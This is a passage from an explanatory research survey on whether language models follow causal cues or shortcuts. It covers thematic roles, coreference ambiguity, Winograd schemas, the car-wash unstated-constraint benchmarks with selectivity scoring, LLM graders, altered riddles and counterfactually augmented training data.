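Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the models' representations of whole sentences. They used events that either participant could plausibly cause, so that knowledge of the world would not help. From "The lawyer saved the author", for example, they made two further sentences:

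- "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles but changes the syntax.
- "The author saved the lawyer", which keeps the syntax but swaps the roles.

BERT, the smallest GPT-2 model, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion) represented the original sentence as closer to one with swapped roles than to a passive sentence with the same meaning. People who rated the similarity of the same pairs judged the passive sentence to be closer.

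The two measures differ because people rated how alike the sentences were, while a model's representation holds everything that helps it predict words, including grammar. The representation could encode roles even if they have little influence on overall similarity.

Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to find out whether the roles were represented anywhere in the model's internal activity. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 structures that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They then trained a classifier to use that activity to distinguish pairs of sentences with the same roles from pairs with reversed roles. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, which made it harder for the classifier to succeed through a shortcut such as detecting the word "by".

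Accuracy based on the activity of the models' hidden units, which make up the sentence representations, was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of the best layer, in GPT-2, ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures tested. BERT's attention heads did much better. The best of its 144 heads reached 79%, and its accuracy was similar however much the two structures differed. In that head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most structures, whichever was the grammatical subject.

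For comparison, about 70% of the human participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. This figure doesn't measure how accurately people identify agents, because the participants judged only similarity. The attention analysis covered only BERT because it required a model in which words can attend to later words. The classifiers were linear, so they could have missed roles that the hidden units encode nonlinearly.

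Models thus seem to learn something about roles from word prediction, but to give them less weight than people do. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) report results that suggest the same for much smaller models. They trained four models on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary. They then tested the models on *semantic role labelling*, which means identifying who did what in a sentence, using questions such as "Who took a walk?"

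| What the researchers trained on the role questions | Score, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and answer layer, with the rest of the network random | 24–26 |
| Vocabulary and answer layer, with the rest as word prediction left it | 36–45 |
| The whole model | 45–66 |

The score measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer, out of 100. Training on word prediction added 12 to 19 points over a random network, and training on the task itself added another 8 to 21. However, the sentences were ordinary. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", only the dog could plausibly be walking, so some of the gain may come from plausibility rather than sentence structure.

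### More recent models

*LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) applies large language models to semantic role labelling, and *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) swaps subjects and objects to create unusual scenes for open-source models that process images. No published work appears to test the leading models of 2026 on role swaps that keep every word the same.

The closest evidence comes from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, late 2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on sentences with nested clauses. Some were plausible, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced." The implausible versions gave each noun the typical actions of another, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted." Word associations suggest that the horse neighed, but the sentence structure makes it the elephant.

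The dataset has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. Without extended reasoning, the models answered about 80% correctly with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% with six. They did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and at six the average gap was over nine points. These models therefore appear to follow sentence structure when it is simple and rely more on association as it becomes harder to parse.

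That average probably understates the effect on some questions, because plausibility lowered accuracy on questions about an action's result, which offsets part of the gain on other questions. Claude's median gap across all combinations of question type and nesting level was 26.8 points.

Extended reasoning improved accuracy, but in their written reasoning the models still sometimes gave the plausible relationship instead of the stated one, or refused to give an implausible one. In a small trial with 24 people, plausibility helped at some levels of nesting and hurt at others, with no steady increase. The plausible and implausible sentences also contained different words, so the comparison is less strict than one that only swaps the roles. A rare verb such as "trumpeted at" could make a question harder regardless of plausibility.

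### When a pronoun could mean either person

Pronouns can test what happens when the cue is missing. *Coreference resolution* means deciding which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" most naturally refers to Matthew, since people send emails to ask things. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could refer to either woman.

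Both sentences come from AmbiCoref, a dataset of 962 clear and 968 ambiguous sentences. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave all 1,930 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B three times each. The models had the same five options as earlier human annotators: definitely or probably one person, definitely or probably the other, or mostly ambiguous. The researchers then measured how often the answers to a sentence were all the same.

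| | Same answer, clear sentences (%) | Same answer, ambiguous sentences (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 40.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 23.6 | 2.1 |

Removing the cue made people's answers much less consistent but barely affected the consistency of the models' answers. But the human figure measures agreement between different people, while a model's figure measures agreement between repeated runs of one system, so a model could recognise an ambiguous sentence as ambiguous on every run and score as perfectly consistent. The distribution of answers is more informative. People chose "mostly ambiguous" much more often for the ambiguous sentences, GPT-4o chose it only slightly more often, and Llama's rate hardly changed.

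A gender gap in the models' scores on the clear sentences suggests a shortcut. The names and pronouns in each sentence were either all male or all female, so gender could not help identify the right person. GPT-4o chose the expected answer for 52% of the male sentences and 35% of the female ones, and Llama did so for 48% and 29%. People's scores on the two sets differed by less than four percentage points.

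Shore and colleagues next tried prompts that invited the models to answer "ambiguous". They wanted the models to resolve the clear sentences and detect the ambiguous ones.

| System | Prompt | Clear sentences resolved (%) | Ambiguous sentences detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | the question alone | 90.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | answer "ambiguous" if it is | 86.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | think step by step | 42.9 | 75.2 |
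| GPT-4o | the question alone | 87.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | answer "ambiguous" if it is | 41.9 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | can the ambiguity be resolved? | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| o3 | answer "ambiguous" if it is | 41.6 | 73.2 |
| People | five options | 76.8 | 78.5 |

No prompt led the models to score high on both ambiguous and clear sentences. With the question alone, they nearly always picked a person. When a prompt helped them detect more ambiguous sentences, they also called many clear ones ambiguous. This trade-off remained when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and also in o3, a model trained to reason before it answers. The prompt's wording may partly explain GPT-4o's most extreme result, since asking whether "the ambiguity" can be resolved implies that there is some.

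Much of this pattern could come from a change in how readily a model answers "ambiguous", with little change in its ability to tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones. If a model gave that answer to a fixed share *q* of all sentences, regardless of their content, it would detect *q* of the ambiguous ones and resolve at most 1 − *q* of the clear ones. With the second prompt, GPT-4o resolved 42% of the clear sentences, above its limit of about 17%, so it distinguished the two kinds to some extent. Llama resolved 86% with the same prompt, which is below its limit of 94% and therefore isn't evidence that it distinguished them.

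The scoring favoured people, who scored far higher than the models. "Probably Matthew" counted as a correct resolution if the sentence was clear and as a detection if it was ambiguous, so someone who always answered "probably" could do well on both. The models had no middle option in these prompts. The "clear" sentences also only lean towards one reading, and people chose "definitely" the expected person just 51% of the time, so some of the models' "ambiguous" answers to them are defensible. Llama's failure to flag ambiguity when the prompt explicitly allowed it is harder to explain by these flaws in the test.

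Shore and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because tests usually give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty, but their study does not test this.

### Winograd schemas

A *Winograd schema* is a minimal pair of sentences that differ in one word, which determines what a pronoun refers to. In the usual example, "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big", the causal cue, becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The designers intended that no statistical association between the words would reveal the answer.

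By 2019, language models scored over 90% on the original set of 273 sentences. Researchers doubted that this showed common sense, since some sentences contained helpful associations and many had appeared on the web. They responded with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, filtered by an algorithm to remove clues that a machine could exploit. Some of these sentences have no twin, so the set only partly follows the minimal-pair design.

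In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences and 100 of the original Winograd sentences so that the blank came at the end but the meaning stayed the same. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the rewritten validation set. The accuracy of Llama 2 70B, the strongest model on the original wording, fell from 78% to 70% on the validation set and from 88% to 66% on the Winograd sample.

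Memorisation could explain the larger fall on the Winograd sentences, which are common in training data, but it explains little of the fall on WinoGrande. The training data for the older Pythia models contained none of the WinoGrande validation sentences, and those models also did worse on the new versions. The data that the researchers used to check the first Llama models contained 22 of the sentences, but the models did not do significantly better on those.

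The scoring changed along with the wording, which makes the drop in scores hard to interpret. For the original sentences, the researchers inserted each candidate in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. When the blank came at the end, no words followed it, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model might then favour "suitcase" over "trophy" because it is the more common word. Gevers and colleagues consider the new score a better measure of coreference, but they acknowledge that it could account for the drop. Their result shows that a WinoGrande score depends on how the test presents and scores the sentences, but not that the models had relied on any particular shortcut.

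Other edits test for shortcuts more directly. Gevers and colleagues report that accuracy also fell when researchers swapped the positions of the two candidates or chose candidates with stronger associations to the wrong answer. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) similarly concludes that language models have improved on standard coreference benchmarks more broadly, but that slight changes to the context often lead them to make errors a person would not be expected to make.

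## Do current models notice when an unstated constraint applies and when it does not?

In most of the tests so far, the text contains the words that determine the answer, but everyday questions often leave something for the reader to supply. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question of this kind, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking. The short distance is a shortcut to that answer, because people usually walk such distances. The causal cue is the need to bring the car, which the question implies but does not state.

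Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 of the 53 models recommended driving, the correct answer, when the company Opper AI first asked them the car wash question. When Opper AI asked each model ten more times, only five recommended driving every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between driving and walking, 28.5% also made the mistake of choosing walking.

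Some correct answers gave reasons unrelated to the car. One answer from a model called Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving. All ten later attempts repeated this argument but recommended walking.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

A model can also be right by accident without giving odd reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model could recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. These explanations predict different answers once the constraint is gone. If the user is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, a model that took the car into account will switch to walking, while a model that favours the safe answer will still recommend driving.

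A preference for the safe answer is also a shortcut, and a test in which the constraint always applies cannot detect it. A model that always recommends driving to a nearby car wash will be right when the user wants to wash the car but wrong when the user wants a gift card. A model that recommends walking because the distance is short will make the opposite errors, so a tester needs both versions of the question.

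Li and colleagues score the two versions together. Call driving the *cautious action*, meaning the one that the constraint would require. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses it when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses it when an edit has removed the constraint. Then

selectivity = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)]

over-activation = p_R

under-activation = 1 − p_A

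On the researchers' set of 100 paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the constraint applied and 18% of the time when it did not. The table compares Claude with a hypothetical model that always chooses the cautious action.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Always cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (1.00 + 0.82) = 0.91 | ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50 |
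| Over-activation | 0.18 | 1 |
| Under-activation | 1 − 1.00 = 0 | 0 |

A test that included only the versions with the constraint would give both models 100%. The amount by which such a test overstates balanced accuracy is

p_A − balanced accuracy = ½ × (over-activation − under-activation),

which is 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.6. The one-sided test therefore flatters any model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones.

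### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues first studied seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities they could read. They asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance, they calculated the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". Distance should affect the answer for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, since the car has to be there however close it is. If a model treated this constraint as decisive, its car-wash curve would be flat and below zero.

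As distance increased, the preference for walking to the car wash faded in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The constraint lowered the car-wash curve but did not flatten it in any model. This resembles the log-odds formula for training, in which the shortcut and the cue each add their own amount.

| Model | Log-odds of walking 10 m for coffee | Log-odds of walking 10 m to the car wash | Average shift over all distances | Shortest distance with "drive" for the car wash |
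|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Li and colleagues' description of the shift as roughly constant is only partly true. Two curves can be highly correlated even when one is steeper than the other. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances, so the constraint also weakened the effect of distance somewhat.

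GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that recommended driving at every distance. Its preference for walking was weak even when the errand was getting coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. Its success was not reliable, however, as it recommended driving in only one of ten attempts in Opper AI's test.

Two other errands, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre, produced similar curves. In sweeps that varied the price of a service or the distance to carry a heavy purchase, the curves still followed the irrelevant cue, but most models chose correctly at every value because the constraint outweighed the cue. In all these tests, the researchers read the probabilities directly after the word "Final:", so the models could not write out reasoning first. The curves may not describe a model that reasons before it answers.

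### Which constraints do models miss?

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday prompts, and tested 14 models on it. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated constraint conflicts with a tempting cue such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method. The models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average, but only 61.5% when the constraint was that some object had to be at the destination. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy fell from 84.3% with the weakest cue to 70.0% with the strongest.

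HOB also includes 141 rewrites that remove the constraint, on which average accuracy was 73.9%. This suggests that models sometimes apply the constraint when it is absent, but the rewrites changed too much else to prove it. In an audit of 100 pairs, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only four pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

The researchers therefore built CORE-100, whose 100 scenarios each have two versions that differ by a median of two tokens. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes an object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. In July 2026, ten models answered every prompt seven times, choosing between two labelled options. No published paired test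 appears to cover models released since September 2026.

| Model | Cautious action when the constraint applies (p_A) | Cautious action when it is removed (p_R) | Selectivity | p_A when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
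| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so a test that checked only for under-activation would overstate every model's performance. It would also change the rankings, since Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on p_A alone but fourth on selectivity, although the leading models' margins of error overlap.

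Over-activation averaged between 19% and 28% for every kind of constraint, but under-activation occurred mostly in the 16 scenarios where an object had to be present, as at the car wash. The average p_A was 0.73 in those scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 in the others. When a user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time. Two of the ten models made no errors of this kind, so the problem is no longer universal.

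Stating the missing fact helped the models that had overlooked it. The researchers added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by no more than 7 for any other model.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) argues that models often represent an unstated constraint internally but do not use it when deciding. Its results also support the finding of over-activation, since seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to give the cautious answer even when the constraint was absent.

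The human selectivity of 0.87 is a generous estimate because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. Keeping only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed guarantees a human p_A of at least 0.8 and a p_R of at most 0.2, so human selectivity must be at least 0.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better than people at such questions, and the other models may be closer to people than the table suggests.

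Selectivity also gives both errors equal weight, although their consequences can differ. A person who walks to the car wash cannot have the car washed, but a person who drives to buy a gift card still gets the card. Over-activation may therefore be tolerable in an adviser, but it matters as much as the opposite error as evidence about reasoning, because it shows that the answer did not depend on the constraint.

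### Tests in which the trap is always there

Other benchmarks cover more kinds of mistake but do not include versions of their questions in which the constraint is absent. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and another asks whether to google a fix for a broken internet connection or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the one about the rental car, which were among the hardest.

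Each category has only five questions, and the reported totals imply three answers to each, although the text describes ten. Extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the rental-car category by 6.7 points, which would be one answer out of 15. It raised overall scores by about three points for both models that Tang tested with and without it.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise hidden among numbers. In one, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not calculate an answer as though the plan were possible. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%.

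The researchers deliberately kept requests that had fooled one of four strong models, and all four were among the 12 they then evaluated, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Models also did worse on requests with more numbers, but those requests may have differed in other ways.

Models sometimes noticed the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all requests, while it noticed and declined on 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the impossible premise by itself, the models rejected it 90% to 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppressed it. That is plausible, but every premise in the follow-up questions was impossible, so a model that called everything impossible would also have done well.

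### Would the gains from prompting survive paired scoring?

Several studies report that a better prompt largely solves the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order (the STAR framework), it recommended driving 85% of the time. Supplying facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the rate to only 30%. Combining STAR with those facts and further background raised it to 100%.

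A follow-up by Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found that the gain depended on the surrounding instructions. With the short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials. When the same framework was part of the prompt for Jo's interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, the model answered "drive" in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the user profile. Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One response began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the framework and concluded that the user had to drive.

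Wu and colleagues also report that telling models to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other prompts added 18 to 22 points.

None of these studies included versions without the constraint, so their gains could come from better reasoning or from more caution. With the STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a p_A of 0.85 on the car-wash question. Its selectivity could range from −0.15, if it always recommended driving to buy a gift card, to 0.85, if it never did. Similarly, a warning that a request may contain an impossible premise could make a model reject requests that are possible.

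Li and colleagues tested prompts on both versions by placing each of four instructions before the CORE-100 questions for four models. The table shows the change in selectivity.

| Instruction | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +0.009 | +0.001 | −0.013 | +0.004 |
| List the conditions that the goal requires | −0.019 | −0.044 | +0.027 | −0.010 |
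| Break the goal into steps or resources | −0.056 | −0.014 | +0.010 | +0.041 |
| Imagine that the main resource or place is absent | −0.070 | +0.009 | +0.026 | −0.311 |

The first three instructions were the main test, and of their 12 results, only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fourth instruction was the most harmful. Under it, DeepSeek R1's p_A hardly changed, but the model chose the cautious action far more often when the constraint was absent, which a one-sided test would not have detected.

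Listing conditions had seemed much more effective on HOB, where the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's gain came from prompts without the constraint, while its score on prompts where the constraint applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so greater caution cannot explain its gain. Li and colleagues could not determine why the gain disappeared on CORE-100, because the two tests differ in wording, format and scoring.

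The format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line of the response, so a model that does not reason before responding would have to choose an answer before it could follow the instruction. Jo blames the same order for the failures of the long prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a reliable gain, does reason first. The CORE-100 results are therefore strong evidence against these prompts in this format, but weaker evidence against prompts that make a model reason before it answers.

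Some of the gain on the car-wash question would probably remain if the model were also tested on a request to buy a gift card. With the basic STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures. The gift-card request gives it no reason to mention moving the car, so it might well switch to "walk". But no one appears to have run that comparison, and instructions to break down the goal, the closest equivalent in CORE-100, changed selectivity by only −0.056 to +0.041.

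### Graders can make the same mistake

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers, and the grader can also apply a constraint where it doesn't hold. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When the instructions instead described the scenario's original constraint, it still graded every response correctly where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong where an edit had removed the constraint.

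A study that reused one set of grading instructions for both versions would therefore report over-activation even in a perfect model. CORE-100's main results avoid this problem because a simple program reads which option the model chose. HOB's grader is given a description of the constraint, which for the rewritten prompts states that the constraint has been removed. Human checkers still agreed with this grader less often on the rewrites (75% to 87%) than on other prompts (89% to 97%).

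### Famous puzzles with one fact changed

Altered puzzles test a related shortcut, in which familiar wording prompts a memorised answer. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in an accident, and the boy's surgeon says, "He is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, reports that models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died or to stress that the surgeon was male. The altered riddle is a cue-reversed input because the wording still suggests "mother" but the facts rule it out.

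The paper compares this to the Moses illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. On this view, an isolated mistake of this kind shows that the answer came from the familiar wording in that case, but it doesn't prove that the model cannot reason, since people who can reason make similar mistakes.

Larger studies suggest that models also fail on altered versions of puzzles other than the surgeon riddle. *Phantom Recall* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different correct answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the original solution. Prompting the models to use structured reasoning improved the results but did not close the gap.

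*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives more direct evidence that memory causes such errors. It paired real riddles with lookalikes that had plain, literal answers. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. The more strongly a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve its lookalike. If the lookalikes were merely harder, we would not expect models to do worse on them when they had memorised the originals more strongly.

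The car-wash question is now well known, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen it in training, which would raise their scores when the constraint applies. Memorisation would still be detectable when the constraint does not apply, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would recommend driving 50 metres to buy a gift card.

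## Does training on examples rewritten by people remove the shortcut?

A model learns a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label in its training data, so one remedy is to change the data to remove that correlation. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite film reviews and inference pairs, changing as little as possible while making a different label correct. They then trained models on the originals and the rewrites together.

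### How people rewrote the examples

The researchers took about 2,500 IMDb reviews, half of them favourable, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite them. Each worker had to make the opposite label accurate with a few changes, keeping the review coherent and altering nothing unnecessarily. Two workers rewrote each review, spending about five minutes each. The researchers read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one version of each review.

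In one favourable review, of the film *Election*, the changes included these:

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" | "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing 'thriller-drama'" |
| "taking a deep and realistic view" | "taking a 'deep' and 'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |

The rewritten review still describes a thriller-drama, but now it is a complaint.

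For natural language inference, workers wrote four new versions of each original pair. Two changed only the hypothesis and two changed only the premise, one for each of the other two labels. For example, the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" was paired with a hypothesis that contradicted it, "The man has no glasses". Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails, and to "The man wears bifocals", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts. The training set had about 1,700 original pairs and 6,700 rewritten ones.

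### What the models learned

The table gives accuracy on reviews for BERT and for a simple classifier that assigns each word a fixed weight.

| Training reviews | Simple classifier, original test (%) | Simple classifier, rewritten test (%) | BERT, original test (%) | BERT, rewritten test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
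| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The simple classifier trained on original reviews scored close to chance on the rewritten ones, and ten times as much original data raised that score by only ten points. Training on both kinds closed most of the gap between its scores on original and rewritten reviews, but lowered its score on original reviews by one or two points compared with training on the same amount of original data alone. BERT had much less room for improvement, since it scored only about five points lower on the rewritten reviews than on the originals, even without training on any rewritten ones.

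A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as evidence of an unfavourable review and "romantic" as evidence of a favourable one. When it was trained on both the originals and the rewrites, these genre words no longer predicted the verdict. A worker who turns an unfavourable horror review into a favourable one leaves "horror" in place, so the word occurs equally often with both labels and adds nothing to the log-odds in the earlier formula. The same is true of every word the workers leave alone, so nobody has to identify the shortcuts in advance.

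The same workers rewrote the training and test reviews, so a model could also have gained by learning how those workers edit. BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time. Scores on other kinds of text are therefore better evidence. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the combined set of original and rewritten reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

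In natural language inference, BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs but 44.6% on pairs with a rewritten premise. When trained on the same number of pairs, but with original and rewritten pairs combined, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. Training on the full SNLI set of 500,000 pairs gave only 54.3% on the rewritten premises. Training on the combined set also lowered the accuracy of a classifier that saw only the hypotheses, from 60.2% to 44.0%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%, so the hypotheses still contained some hints about the label.

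### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

A follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues in 2020 tested whether the edited words were the causal cue. It began with a linear model in which one feature determines the label and a second is only correlated with the first. The best predictor gives the second feature no weight if the first is measured perfectly, but shifts some weight to it if the measurement is noisy, because the second feature carries some of the information lost to noise. A network that detects the causal cue imperfectly may rely on a shortcut for the same reason.

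Noise in the causal words of the training data should make a model rely more on shortcuts, and so reduce its accuracy most on other kinds of text. Noise in the remaining words should reduce that accuracy less, and might even raise it. To test this, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. They measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing either all the causal words or all the others.

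| Classifier | Edited words replaced: IMDb | Edited words replaced: Yelp | Unedited words replaced: IMDb | Unedited words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Noise in the edited words and noise in the unedited words did similar damage on IMDb, but on Yelp noise in the edited words did far more, even though reviews contain many more unedited words. This pattern did not appear when the researchers chose the important words automatically, using a model's attention or gradients, so the human editors had found something that those methods missed.

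The inference results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Noise in the words that people had highlighted as decisive lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while noise in the other words lowered it to 70.8%. But the researchers had selected pairs with at least ten highlighted words, so noise in the highlighted words often destroyed more of the text.

BERT's loss of 13.6 points on Yelp does not fit the idea that unedited words carry only shortcuts. The random words may have made the training reviews too unlike real ones, or some of the words that the editors left alone may also help determine the label. The main objection to the method starts from this second possibility.

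### Why partial editing can backfire

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and rewritten inference pairs and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The rewritten data gave no advantage on MNLI. Adding the rewritten pairs did give better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but this may have come from having more text. Five versions of one example also contain less variety than five separate examples. The combined set had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

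Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed a deeper reason. Suppose a premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same while the label changes, as a shortcut feature would, so the model learns to ignore the number.

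Their mathematical version has a label y that is equally often 1 and −1. Each feature *j* has the value

x_j = y × m_j + noise,

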